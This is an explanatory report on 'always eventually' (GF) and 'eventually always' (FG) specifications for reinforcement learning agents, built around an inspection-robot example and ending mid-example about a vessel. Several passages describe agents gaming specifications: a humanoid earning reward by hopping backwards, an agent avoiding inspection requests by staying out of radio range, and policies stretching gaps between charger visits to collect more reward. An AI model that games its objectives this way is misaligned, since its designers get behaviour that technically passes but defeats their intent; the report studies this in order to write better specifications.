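# Always-eventually specifications as liveness requirements in safety-critical reinforcement learning

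## What does "always eventually" require of a learning agent?

An always-eventually specification requires a condition to hold again and again, forever. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charger. Engineers write this as GF p in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "always", F means "eventually" and p is the condition. LTL formulas are true or false of infinite sequences. Engineers first used LTL to verify systems, and researchers now also use it to set tasks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to act by trial and error. Swapping the two letters gives FG p, "eventually always p", which requires p to hold permanently from some point on.

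Both formulas suit tasks that have no natural end. Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in tasks that finish and start over, such as board games. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) contrast these with monitoring and process control, where the agent interacts with its surroundings continuously and never starts over. They argue that short-term rewards often fail to capture the goal of such tasks, and that a specification over infinite sequences is more natural.

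### The robot and its traces

For example, an inspection robot might work in a factory with its charger at one end of a corridor, the site it inspects at the other, and an open pit somewhere in the building.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models the robot and its surroundings using states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. In the simplest version, the state is the robot's position. If the robot drives forward on a wet floor, the model might give probability 0.95 to the next cell and 0.05 to staying put. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything else that affects what happens next, such as the battery charge, has to be included in the state.

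A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, is Markovian if it uses only the current state and history-dependent if it may also use earlier states and actions. Suppose the state is position alone. A Markovian policy that always picks the same action in the middle of the corridor sends the robot towards the same end every time, so the robot cannot keep visiting both ends. One bit of memory, recording which end it visited last, solves the problem. Tossing a coin at each step in the corridor also works with probability one, though the robot will wander a good deal. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, note that the best policy for an LTL task generally depends on history, unlike the best policy for an ordinary discounted reward.

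A proposition is a statement that is either true or false in each state. The robot example uses three: c for "at the charger", i for "at the inspection site" and h for "in the hazard", meaning the pit. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, and the sequence of these sets as the robot moves is called a trace. If the robot starts at the charger, crosses two empty cells and arrives at the site, its trace begins {c}, { }, { }, {i}. No set in the trace contains both c and i, because the charger and the site are in different places.

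Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) use a similar robot in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, one that surveys the rooms of a building and recharges between rounds. They add a new set of labels to the sequence only when the labels change. This report instead uses one set per time step, so even a robot that stays at its charger forever has an infinite trace: {c}, {c}, {c} and so on.

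### Reading GF p and FG p

Number the steps of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on. The two operators look forward from a given step n:

- F p holds at step n if p is true at some step m ≥ n.
- G p holds at step n if p is true at every step m ≥ n.

The present counts as part of the future, so if p is true now, so is F p. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Either operator can express the other using negation (¬). For example, "always p" means the same as "not eventually not p", or G p = ¬F ¬p.

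The formula GF p holds if F p is true at every step, that is, if for every step n there is some step m ≥ n at which p is true. This is equivalent to p being true infinitely often. If p were true only finitely many times, there would be a step from which p is never true again, so F p would be false at that step and GF p would fail. If p is true infinitely many times, only finitely many of those times can come before any given step n, so at least one comes at n or later.

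FG p reverses the operators and means that p fails only finitely often. It holds if G p is true at some step n, meaning that p is true at n and at every later step. Any failures of p must then occur in the first n steps. Conversely, if p fails only finitely often, G p is true from the step after the last failure.

FG p allows p to switch between true and false before it becomes permanently true. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues found in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how students and researchers misunderstand LTL, that some people wrongly think p must stay true from the first time it becomes true.

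LTL users call GF p recurrence and FG p persistence. Tumova and colleagues recommend recurrence for surveillance and persistence for stability or convergence. The standard example of persistence is a motor that must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there.

Four short traces separate the two formulas:

| Trace | GF p | FG p |
|---|---|---|
| p is true at every step | true | true |
| p is true at steps 0, 2, 4, … and false at the rest | true | false |
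| p is true at one step only | false | false |
| p is false up to step 100 and true at every later step | true | true |

On the alternating trace, p always comes back, so GF p holds, but it never stays, so FG p fails. A single visit to p satisfies neither formula, however early it comes. In the last row, the hundred or so bad steps at the start don't affect whether either formula holds, and a million wouldn't either.

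GF p doesn't set a timetable for p, although people sometimes gloss it as "periodically p". A designer who wants a timetable has to specify it separately. In the experiments of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), for example, a simulated agent must visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps.

### Two facts about the pair

FG p implies GF p on every infinite trace, which is why the table has no row in which FG p is true and GF p is false. Suppose FG p holds, so that p is true from some step n on. For any step k, p is true at the later of k and n, so F p holds at k. Therefore GF p holds. The converse fails on the alternating trace, where GF p is true but FG p is false.

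The other fact concerns negation. GF p fails exactly when there is some step from which p no longer lies ahead. From that step on, p is false forever, and this is what FG ¬p requires. In symbols, a negation that moves inwards past G turns it into F, and past F turns it into G:

¬GF p = F ¬F p = FG ¬p

Replacing p with ¬p gives the corresponding identity ¬FG p = GF ¬p. For the robot, these identities mean that it violates GF c exactly when it makes a last visit to the charger or never visits it. A robot that stays away for a week and then returns has not violated it.

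The two formulas differ only on infinite traces. If a run stopped at a final step, both would require that p be true at that step.

### The robot's full requirement

The robot must never enter the pit, must keep returning to its charger and must keep returning to the site. With ∧ for "and", the requirement is:

G ¬h ∧ GF c ∧ GF i

The first part is a safety property because a single step in the pit violates it permanently. The other two are liveness properties because, whatever the robot has done so far, some continuation would still satisfy them.

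Each part of the specification rules out behaviour that the rest would allow. Without GF i, the robot could park at the charger forever, which satisfies FG c and therefore GF c. GF i rules this out because a robot that stays at the charger never sees the site again, so its behaviour satisfies FG ¬i, the negation of GF i. For the same reason, if the designer writes FG c instead of GF c, the resulting formula FG c ∧ GF i has no satisfying trace, and no amount of training will produce a policy that satisfies it.

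Other small changes to the formula also alter its meaning. GF (c ∧ i) requires the robot to be at the charger and at the site at the same moment, infinitely often, which is impossible. Writing ¬G h instead of G ¬h forbids only a robot that spends every step in the pit. Some changes that look significant leave the meaning unchanged. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes an agent that must loop between a yellow zone and a red zone while avoiding a blue one, and writes the loop as GF (y ∧ XF r), where X means "at the next step". For the robot, the same pattern is GF (i ∧ XF c), which means that infinitely often the robot is at the site and will later be at the charger. This is equivalent to GF i ∧ GF c. If the robot visits both places infinitely often, a charger visit follows every site visit. Conversely, if a charger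 visit follows infinitely many site visits, the robot must also visit the charger infinitely often.

In a random environment, the same policy can produce both traces that satisfy the requirement and traces that violate it. A policy and an MDP together determine a probability distribution over traces, and the policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a trace drawn from this distribution satisfies the formula. Voloshin and colleagues treat finding the policy with the highest satisfaction probability as the standard starting point for learning with LTL.

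Suppose the robot starts in a storeroom and has to leave by a ramp beside the pit, with a 2% chance of falling in. Once past the ramp, it circulates safely between charger and site forever. Its satisfaction probability is 0.98. Now suppose the ramp is in the corridor, and the robot crosses it once per round trip. The probability of surviving n round trips is 0.98^n, which is about 13% for n = 100 and tends to zero as n grows. The satisfaction probability is then exactly 0, even though the robot may work for a long time before it falls. Staying at the charger also scores 0, because it violates GF i. If there is no other route, every policy scores 0, so satisfaction probability cannot be used to choose between them.

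### Why not simply write a reward?

Reinforcement learning usually defines a task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, normally discounted so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor below 1. Writing a reward function by hand is mostly trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications that described how their rewards were designed, and all eight used trial and error. The result can still miss the intended behaviour. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated humanoid could earn at least 75% of a benchmark's reward for walking or crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) add that checking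 whether a finished reward is correct is as hard as designing it.

More careful tuning also cannot help when no correct penalty exists, and whether one exists can depend on the environment's transition probabilities. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The alternative reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The alternative is better for any p below 1, because the first action always violates the specification. Suppose the agent receives +1 at the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The discounted penalty for being stuck forever is five times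 that for one bad step, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, so the expected penalty of the alternative is 5p times that of the first action. At p = 0.1 the ratio is 0.5, and any r above 0.16 produces the right choice. At p = 0.3 the ratio is 1.5, and no penalty works, however large.

In LTL, the task is ¬b U g, which means "no bad state until the goal" (U stands for "until"). The first action satisfies the formula with probability 0 and the alternative with probability 1 − p, so the alternative correctly ranks higher for every p below 1, and the designer does not have to change the formula when the environment changes. I think this is the best reason for using logic here. Learning can still use rewards, since an algorithm can construct the reward from the formula.

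People also write wrong formulas. When Greenman and colleagues asked researchers who already knew some LTL to translate English sentences into it, 28% of the answers were wrong, and among students the figure was 47%. The most common kind of mistake involved G, usually omitting it. Omitting it from the robot's formula turns GF c into F c, which the robot satisfies even if it charges only once. One remedy is to reuse existing formulas. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) offers a catalogue of them, including some for patrolling, and a tool that translates structured English into logic.

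## Why does "always eventually" count as liveness, and what does it leave unsaid?

A robot that stays forever in an empty stretch of corridor never falls into the pit, so it satisfies the safety part of its specification, G ¬h. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the classic example from software, in which a rule forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. A program that never lets either process use the resource obeys this rule. Neither G ¬h nor the rule includes a liveness property.

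### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms informally in 1977. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property states that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the second idea exact. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences, so the property GF p is the set of all traces that satisfy GF p. For a property P, their definitions come to this:

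- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

No finite beginning can therefore make a liveness property impossible to satisfy, whereas the robot's first step into the pit permanently violates G ¬h. Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition of liveness would work. If some finite beginning had no continuation that satisfied the property, that beginning would be a bad thing that the property rules out, and the property would be at least partly a safety property.

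GF p is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be continued with p true at every step. The whole trace then has infinitely many steps at which p is true, so it satisfies GF p. This requires only that p can be true.

The same continuation proves that FG p is a liveness property too, since p can then fail only during the finite beginning. So the label "liveness" doesn't distinguish the two formulas. Neither is a safety property, because no finite beginning rules either one out. Tripakis (2019), in a set of university lecture slides titled *Formal Specification*, distinguishes safety from liveness violations by the error traces needed to show them. A finite trace is enough for a safety violation, while a liveness violation requires an infinite one.

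The "good thing" in GF c is an infinite collection of visits to the charger, since a robot that makes one visit and never returns violates the formula. Alpern and Schneider describe the good thing in starvation freedom, a property of the same shape that requires a process to make progress infinitely often, as an infinite collection of separate events. Bad things differ in that they always happen at some identifiable step.

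The definitions cover all sequences, including those that are impossible in the robot's environment. If the pit has no exit, a robot that has fallen in can never charge again. GF c is still a liveness property, because the definitions include the sequence "pit, then charger forever" even though the robot can't produce it. Liveness depends only on the formula, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot can always recover, which depends on the MDP.

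### Recurrence and persistence

Manna and Pnueli sort properties by how often a good thing must occur, and this does separate GF p from FG p. They start from a test that looks only at the past, so that every finite beginning of a trace either passes or fails. For the robot, the test might be "it is at the charger now" or "it has visited the site since it last charged". The class of a property then depends on how many of a trace's beginnings must pass:

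| Class | Beginnings that must pass | Standard formula | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | G p | G ¬h: it never enters the pit |
| Guarantee | at least one | F p | F c: it charges at least once |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | GF p | GF c: it keeps returning to the charger |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | FG p | FG c: it ends up at the charger for good |

Negation swaps recurrence and persistence, because ¬GF p = FG ¬p. Both classes contain every safety property and every guarantee property. For example, F p holds exactly when infinitely many steps have p at or before them, which is a recurrence condition. The containment is strict because, according to Manna and Pnueli, no finite combination of safety and guarantee formulas using "and", "or" and "not" can express GF p.

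FG p is not a recurrence property. Suppose there were a test on finite beginnings that a trace passes infinitely often exactly when it satisfies FG p. We can build a trace by keeping p true until the trace passes the test, which must happen because p true forever satisfies FG p. We then let p fail once and keep it true again until the trace passes the test at a later step. This must also happen, because one failure followed by p forever still satisfies FG p. Repeating this forever gives a trace that passes the test infinitely often while p also fails infinitely often. That trace violates FG p, so the test cannot exist. By negation, GF p is not a persistence property.

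An observer who sees only the past can therefore record each visit for GF p, but has no corresponding event to record for FG p. The same limit applies to deterministic Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that accepts an infinite trace if its run passes through an accepting state or transition infinitely often. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a tutorial for Spot, a software tool for LTL and automata, explains that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise any recurrence property that LTL can express, and that a single state is enough for GF p if the automaton marks transitions as accepting. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG p.

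The same tutorial sorts 55 specification patterns from a 1998 catalogue, giving each the narrowest class that fits. It classifies 37 as safety, 12 as recurrence and only one as persistence. The persistence pattern concerns the order of events after a trigger, rather than a condition that eventually holds forever, as in FG p. These counts describe a catalogue, so they don't show how often designers need each pattern.

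Manna and Pnueli call their hierarchy "orthogonal" to the division into safety and liveness. A recurrence property, for example, can be a liveness property, like GF c, or a safety property, like G ¬h. They also show that every property in a class above safety is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property of that same class. The robot's requirement, G ¬h ∧ GF c ∧ GF i, already has this form.

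### Finite beginnings make no difference

Two definitions describe how a property responds to changes at the start of a trace:

- A property is an absolute liveness property if at least one trace satisfies it and putting any finite beginning in front of a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace.
- A property is stable if removing any finite beginning from a satisfying trace leaves a satisfying trace.

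GF p and FG p meet both definitions. Adding or removing n steps changes the number of times p is true, and the number of times it is false, by at most n, so neither number can change from finite to infinite or back. Kazemi and colleagues call a property that meets both definitions a fairness specification and give GF a as their example.

The simpler formulas F c and G c each meet only one of the two definitions. F c is an absolute liveness property because a visit to the charger still counts no matter how many steps are added before it. It isn't stable, because removing the beginning of a run may remove the only visit. G c is stable, but it isn't an absolute liveness property, because adding a single step away from the charger violates it.

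A satisfiable LTL formula φ expresses an absolute liveness property exactly when it is equivalent to Fφ, that is, when any trace that satisfies φ from some later step also satisfies it from the start. Kazemi and colleagues restrict their learning method to such formulas because their agent learns in a single uninterrupted run. Its early exploration is therefore part of the trace, but cannot by itself violate an absolute liveness specification. Exploration can still cause a violation indirectly, by leaving the robot in a pit from which it cannot reach the charger.

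A drawback of stability is that past visits don't count towards satisfying GF c. Even after a robot has visited the charger a million times, the rest of its trace must satisfy the same formula as the whole trace.

### Trying other formulas on the robot

The robot must keep revisiting two separate places, which the simpler formulas cannot express. One visit satisfies F c. A designer could require two visits with F (c ∧ XF c), or any larger number by nesting further, but a robot could still satisfy the formula by making the required number of visits and then stopping. GF c is equivalent to all of these finite requirements together.

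G c has the opposite fault. It forbids the robot from ever leaving the charger, so the robot can't inspect anything.

Persistence also fails, because FG c and FG i are each reasonable alone but contradictory together. If c and i are each false only finitely often, then from some step on both are always true, so FG c ∧ FG i is equivalent to FG (c ∧ i). That would require the robot to be at both ends of the corridor at once. GF c and GF i don't combine in this way. A robot that keeps shuttling between the two places satisfies both, though c and i are never true together.

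This compatibility is not special to chargers and inspection sites. Take any two recurrence properties that are also liveness properties. Because each is live, every finite beginning has a continuation that passes its test once more. So one can extend a trace until it passes the test for one property, then extend it until it passes the test for the other, and go on alternating forever. The resulting trace satisfies both. (Whether a particular robot can produce the trace still depends on its MDP.)

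Liveness properties in general offer no such assurance. FG c and FG i are both live, and their conjunction is empty. Alpern and Schneider use a pair like this to prove something odder: provided there are at least two states, every property whatsoever is the conjunction of two liveness properties. For the robot, their construction gives

G ¬h = (G ¬h ∨ FG c) ∧ (G ¬h ∨ FG i)

where ∨ means "or". Each bracket is live, since a robot that has been in the pit could still end up at the charger for good, or at the site for good, at least on paper. It cannot do both, so the two brackets together leave only G ¬h, a plain safety property. A designer who checks each line of a specification for liveness therefore learns little about the whole.

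Some computer scientists doubted the definition because of such oddities. *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View* agrees with two critics, Dederichs and Weber, that arbitrary liveness properties are "problematic", but argues that "the problem lies in the nature of liveness, not in its definition".

### Requests and answers

Many tasks depend on a trigger. Let r stand for "someone requests an inspection". The response form is

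G (r → F i)

where → means "implies". It requires that every request has a visit to the site at the same step or later. One visit can answer any number of earlier requests.

Without requests, G (r → F i) holds vacuously, and the robot can stay idle forever. GF i is stronger. If the robot visits the site infinitely often, F i is true at every step, so every request is answered. The converse needs requests to keep coming: GF r and G (r → F i) together imply GF i.

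Like GF i, the response form is live and belongs to the recurrence class. Manna and Pnueli show this by rewriting it as "at infinitely many steps, no request is pending". But it is not an absolute liveness property. In Alpern and Schneider's counterexample, a trace with no requests and no answers satisfies the formula, but adding a single request at the start violates it because that request is never answered. They rejected absolute liveness as the general definition of liveness because it would exclude guaranteed service, one of the standard examples.

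For a safety-critical agent, the choice between the two forms depends on how far the designer trusts the trigger. If the rule is "whenever the battery is low, eventually charge" and a broken sensor never reports a low battery, the rule requires nothing. A learning agent might also learn to prevent requests, for instance by staying out of radio range, which satisfies the formula just as answering them would. GF c has no trigger that can fail or be avoided, but it also requires the robot to keep returning to the charger even when its battery is full.

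A weaker version, GF r → GF i, requires infinitely many answers only if there are infinitely many requests. It lets the robot ignore any finite number of requests. Manna and Pnueli warn designers not to take this permission literally, since no system can wait to find out whether the requests will go on forever. A sensible implementation has to try to answer every request.

### The missing deadline

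The most serious objection to GF c is that it sets no deadline. A robot that visits its charger at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, satisfies the formula. By step 1,048,576 it has made 21 visits, and the next is more than a million steps away. GF c is therefore the wrong specification if the battery lasts only a thousand steps. FG c has the same weakness because it allows any finite delay before c holds permanently.

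A learning agent might behave like this if it has something else to gain. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) give a small example with F in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. An agent must eventually visit a goal state, but it earns a reward of 10 for each step in the other state and nothing at the goal. Staying away forever violates the specification, but any finite delay satisfies it, and delaying one step longer always gives a higher discounted total.

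Kazemi and colleagues construct a similar case for GF a, using the average reward per step. Only one of the two states has the label a, and the agent earns its reward, at most 1 per step, by staying in the other. Consider a policy that stays there for k steps, visits a once, then repeats with a larger k each time. It satisfies GF a, and its average reward still tends to 1, the highest possible value. Ever-growing gaps between visits are therefore the best way to satisfy the specification and collect the reward.

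One reply is that such a schedule needs unlimited memory, because the agent has to time longer and longer waits. If a policy with finite memory satisfies GF p with probability one in a finite MDP, its expected gap between visits to p is finite.

1. Combine the state of the MDP with the state of the policy's memory. The result is a finite Markov chain, a process whose current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Call its number of states N.
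2. From every state that the chain can reach, some path leads to p. Otherwise the chain would have a positive probability of arriving at a state after which p never occurs, and GF p would not hold almost surely.
3. The shortest such path takes at most N steps, so each reachable state has a positive probability of seeing p within the next N steps. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities. It is positive because there are only finitely many states.
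4. The probability of going m × N steps without p is then at most (1 − q)^m, which shrinks geometrically. The expected wait is at most N/q.

This removes the doubling schedule, but the bound N/q may be very large. With 1,000 states and q = 0.001, it is a million steps. A 64-bit counter is also finite memory, and a policy could use one to double its gaps until they reach about 9 × 10^18 steps. Finite memory doesn't remove the incentive to delay either. In the example from Kazemi and colleagues, a policy that repeats the cycle with a fixed k earns an average of k/(k + 2). Coming within 1% of the maximum requires k = 198, and coming within 0.1% requires k = 1,998.

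The reply also depends on the MDP being finite. On an endless line, a robot that steps left or right with equal probability returns to its starting point infinitely often almost surely, but its expected return time is infinite.

### Bounded recurrence

A designer who needs a deadline can write one into the formula. F≤k p means that p is true now or within the next k steps, and G F≤k p requires this at every step. A trace violates G F≤k p exactly when p is false for k + 1 steps in a row. The rule from the shielding experiments, which requires a charger visit in every window of 90 steps, has this form.

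The bounded form implies GF p, but its deadline makes it a safety property, because no continuation can repair the trace once p has been false for k + 1 consecutive steps. This is useful in practice because a monitor can detect any violation in finite time. With k = 20, it can report that the doubling schedule breaks the bound at step 53, since the robot is away from its charger at every step from 33 to 53.

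The bound has a drawback when outcomes are random. Suppose p is true with probability 0.5 at each step, independently of the other steps. Then GF p holds almost surely and the average gap between visits is 2 steps, which is excellent recurrence by most standards, but the trace almost surely violates the bound with k = 20. If we divide the trace into separate blocks of 21 steps, p fails throughout any given block with probability 1/2^21, or about one in two million. The blocks are independent and there are infinitely many of them, so almost surely at least one consists entirely of failures.

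It takes a while, and the average can be worked out exactly. Let E(m) be the expected number of steps until p has failed m times in a row. To get there, the process must first reach m − 1 failures in a row and then take one more step. With probability 0.5 that step is another failure and the run is complete. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. Hence

E(m) = E(m − 1) + 1 + 0.5 E(m)

which simplifies to E(m) = 2E(m − 1) + 2. Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14 and in general 2^(m+1) − 2. For m = 21, the answer is 4,194,302 steps.

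Choosing a larger k postpones the violation but doesn't prevent it. At k = 40, the average wait for a violation is about 4.4 trillion steps, but the probability of satisfying the bound over an infinite run is still exactly 0. But over a mission of 10,000 steps, the probability of breaking the bound with k = 20 is only about 0.24%. A bounded requirement therefore makes more sense with a finite mission length or a stated tolerance for failures than as a condition on an infinite run.

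The robot has the same difficulty on a wet floor. If the corridor takes 12 moves to cross and the robot shuttles without pausing, then on a dry floor it is away from the charger for 23 steps per round trip, so k = 23 is the tightest bound it can meet. If each move on the wet floor fails with probability 0.05, leaving the robot where it is, a designer might allow some slack and set k = 30. The robot would then break the bound on about one round trip in 12,000, and over an infinite run it would almost surely do so at some point. It satisfies GF c almost surely on either floor. The designer has to know the corridor's length and how slippery it is to choose k, but not to specify GF c.

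### Visit frequency

Another measure is the fraction of the first N steps at which p is true, as N grows. The coin-toss process and the doubling schedule both satisfy GF p, but this fraction tends to 0.5 for the coin-toss process and to 0 for the doubling schedule, where it is already about 0.002% after a million steps.

Requiring the long-run frequency to stay above some positive level implies GF p, since finitely many visits give a frequency of 0. It also rules out the policy with ever-growing gaps. Kazemi and colleagues point out that any finite-memory policy that visits a infinitely often with probability one does so with some positive long-run frequency f, which limits its average reward in their example to 1 − f. Once a finite Markov chain has settled into a set of states that it never leaves, this frequency is one divided by the average gap between visits.

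However, frequency doesn't enforce a deadline. Suppose p is true at every step of a trace except for 5 steps from step 32, 6 steps from step 64, 7 steps from step 128, and so on. The failures become rare enough that the frequency of p tends to 1, but the gaps grow without limit, so the trace violates every bound k. A robot with a fixed battery capacity would eventually run out of charge on this schedule, despite spending nearly all its time at the charger.

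## Is "eventually always" stricter when outcomes are random?

FG p implies GF p on every trace, so for any single run FG p is the stricter requirement. When outcomes are random, a designer compares probabilities instead, and part of this order survives. For a fixed policy, the traces that satisfy FG p are a subset of those that satisfy GF p, and a subset can't have a higher probability than the whole:

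P(FG p) ≤ P(GF p)

The difference between the two sides is the probability that p is both true infinitely often and false infinitely often.

The highest achievable probability of GF p is also at least as high as that of FG p. A policy that maximises the probability of FG p satisfies GF p with at least the same probability, and a policy that maximises the probability of GF p does at least as well. But the two policies may be very different, and the one that maximises the probability of FG p isn't always the more cautious.

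Rewards give another way to see the inequality. In *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives*, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2008) give each state a reward of 1 or 0, here 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. The limit superior of a run is the highest reward that recurs infinitely often, which equals 1 exactly when GF p holds. The limit inferior is the highest level that the rewards eventually stay at or above, which equals 1 exactly when FG p holds. On every run the limit inferior is at most the limit superior. Their expected values are the probabilities of satisfying FG p and GF p, so the probability of FG p is at most that of GF p.

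### How rare do failures have to be?

The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability theory, show how large the gap can be. They concern a sequence of events, one for each step:

- If the probabilities of the events add up to a finite number, then almost surely only finitely many of the events occur.
- If the events are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, then almost surely infinitely many of them occur.

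Let the event at step t be that p fails, and suppose that failures at different steps are independent. Three failure rates give these results:

| Probability that p fails at step t | Expected failures in the first million steps | P(GF p) | P(FG p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1/(t + 1) | 1.44 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1/(t + 1)² | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |

GF p has probability 1 throughout because p is true with probability at least 0.9 at every step, and these probabilities add up to infinity. The probability of FG p depends on whether the failure probabilities have a finite sum. At any constant failure rate above zero the sum is infinite, so a component that fails once in a billion steps on average satisfies FG p with probability 0.

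At the rate 0.1/(t + 1), the sum is also infinite, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The probability of no failure between step N and a later step M is roughly (N/M)^0.1. It falls to one half when M is 1,024 times N, so an engineer who starts watching at step one million has to wait until about step one billion for an even chance of seeing a failure. The long-run frequency of p is 1, but failures almost surely occur infinitely often.

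Squaring the denominator reduces the sum to about 0.16. The expected number of failures from step 100 onwards is then below 0.001, and the probability of any failure then can't exceed that expected number. This bound tends to zero as the starting step grows, which proves the lemma about finite sums. About 84% of runs at this rate have no failures at all.

The lemma about infinite sums requires failures at different steps to be independent. Suppose a single coin toss before the run decides whether p is always true or always false. The probability of failure is 0.5 at every step, so the sum is infinite, but FG p has probability 0.5 rather than 0.

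An agent that learns while it operates can have a failure rate that falls over time, because many learning algorithms take occasional random actions to gather information, and engineers often reduce the rate of these exploratory actions as training goes on. Suppose each exploratory action has a fixed chance, independent of the rest, of making p fail. An exploration rate that is constant or proportional to 1/t then rules out FG p. A rate proportional to 1/t² avoids this problem, but the agent then almost surely explores only finitely many times. Many proofs that learning converges assume that it tries every action infinitely often. GF p can hold even if the agent explores forever, as long as exploring can't take it to a state from which it can't reach p.

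### End components

In most MDPs failures are not independent, because the agent's current state affects what can happen next. For finite MDPs, end components provide a way to calculate both probabilities. An end component consists of a set of states, together with some of the actions available in each, that meets two conditions:

- None of these actions can lead out of the set.
- Using only these actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other.

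Kazemi and colleagues credit the concept of an end component to de Alfaro (1998). In the inspection robot example, the whole safe corridor is an end component, with the charger at one end and the site at the other. The charger alone, with the action "stay", is a smaller one. When the corridor has a ramp, the robot can fall into the pit while crossing the ramp, so no end component contains both the charger and the site, which is why every policy scored 0 in that version.

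Chatterjee and Henzinger recall that in a finite MDP, whatever policy the agent follows, the set of states it visits infinitely often is almost surely an end component. If the agent keeps using an action that has a 1% chance of leading to some state, it will almost surely reach that state infinitely often, so the state must belong to the set. The agent must also be able to travel between any two states in the set, since it keeps returning to both.

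Conversely, an agent inside an end component can visit all of its states infinitely often with probability one, by choosing at random among the component's actions. Together these facts give the rule for the two formulas:

- The highest probability of GF p is the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains at least one state where p is true.
- The highest probability of FG p is the highest probability of reaching an end component in which p is true in every state.

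To apply the rule for GF p, an algorithm only has to check maximal end components, those that aren't part of a larger one. For FG p, it first deletes every state where p is false and every action that might lead to one, then looks for end components in what remains. Both formulas have polynomial-time algorithms, and a deterministic policy without memory can always achieve the maximum probability for either one. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) uses a similar reduction for automata built from LTL formulas, turning a question about infinite behaviour into one about the probability of reaching a suitable end component.

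Within an end component, the rule depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. An action that leaves p with probability 0.3 has the same effect as one that leaves p with probability 0.000001. The exact probabilities affect only the chance of reaching a suitable component.

This helps GF p and hurts FG p. If the agent keeps getting chances to return to p, and each succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability, one of them almost surely will, whereas an opponent could block them all. Majumdar, Mallik and Soudjani (2020), in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems*, found this difference in their case studies, where the task was to visit a region infinitely often. When they treated the disturbance as an opponent, some fixed disturbance defeated the task from every starting state. When they treated it as random, their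 controller succeeded almost surely. For FG p, if the agent keeps taking actions that could make p fail with at least some fixed positive probability, p will almost surely fail again. The agent must therefore eventually reach a place where even an opponent couldn't force it out of p.

Majumdar and colleagues also describe a two-step method for GF p. It finds the states from which the agent can satisfy GF p almost surely, then maximises the probability of reaching one of them. This gives the right answer in a finite MDP, but they show that it gives only a lower bound in continuous state spaces. A chain with infinitely many separate states is enough to show why. Suppose that from state n the agent moves to state n + 1 with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1)² and otherwise falls into a trap, and that p is true everywhere except in the trap. Starting from state n, the agent avoids the trap forever with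 probability n/(n + 1). This is below 1 for every n, so the method finds no state from which success is almost sure and returns 0, although the true probability from state 1 is one half.

### When do the two probabilities coincide?

For a given policy, P(GF p) = P(FG p) exactly when p almost surely settles, meaning that from some step on it is either always true or always false. Some propositions settle under every policy because they describe permanent changes. Once a robot has delivered a parcel, "delivered" stays true, so GF and FG both mean that the robot eventually delivers it. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) use this in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* to treat both reaching a goal and avoiding a trap forever as special cases of visiting a set of states infinitely often. This works whenever the agent can never leave the goal or the trap.

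The maximum probabilities of FG p and GF p can be equal even if the agent could keep p changing forever. They are equal exactly when some policy that is optimal for GF p makes p eventually stop changing with probability 1. For example, if the robot can stay at its charger, the best probability for FG c is the same as for GF c. A robot that shuttles back and forth forever still satisfies GF c with probability 1 and FG c with probability 0.

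Kazemi and colleagues consider communicating MDPs, in which every state is reachable from every other under some policy. In these MDPs, the highest probability with which a policy can satisfy GF p or FG p is either 0 or 1, because intermediate values require an irreversible step. For GF p it is 1 if p is true in at least one state, but for FG p it is 1 only if some end component consists entirely of states where p is true.

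### A vessel that can hold or anchor

Suppose a vessel has to stay at a marked position, and let p mean "in position". It starts in position and has two options. If it uses its engines to stay there, it drifts off with probability 0.01 at each step, and once off position it returns with probability 0.9 at each step. If it anchors, then with probability 0.8 the anchor fixes it in position forever, and with probability 0.2 the attempt wrecks it.

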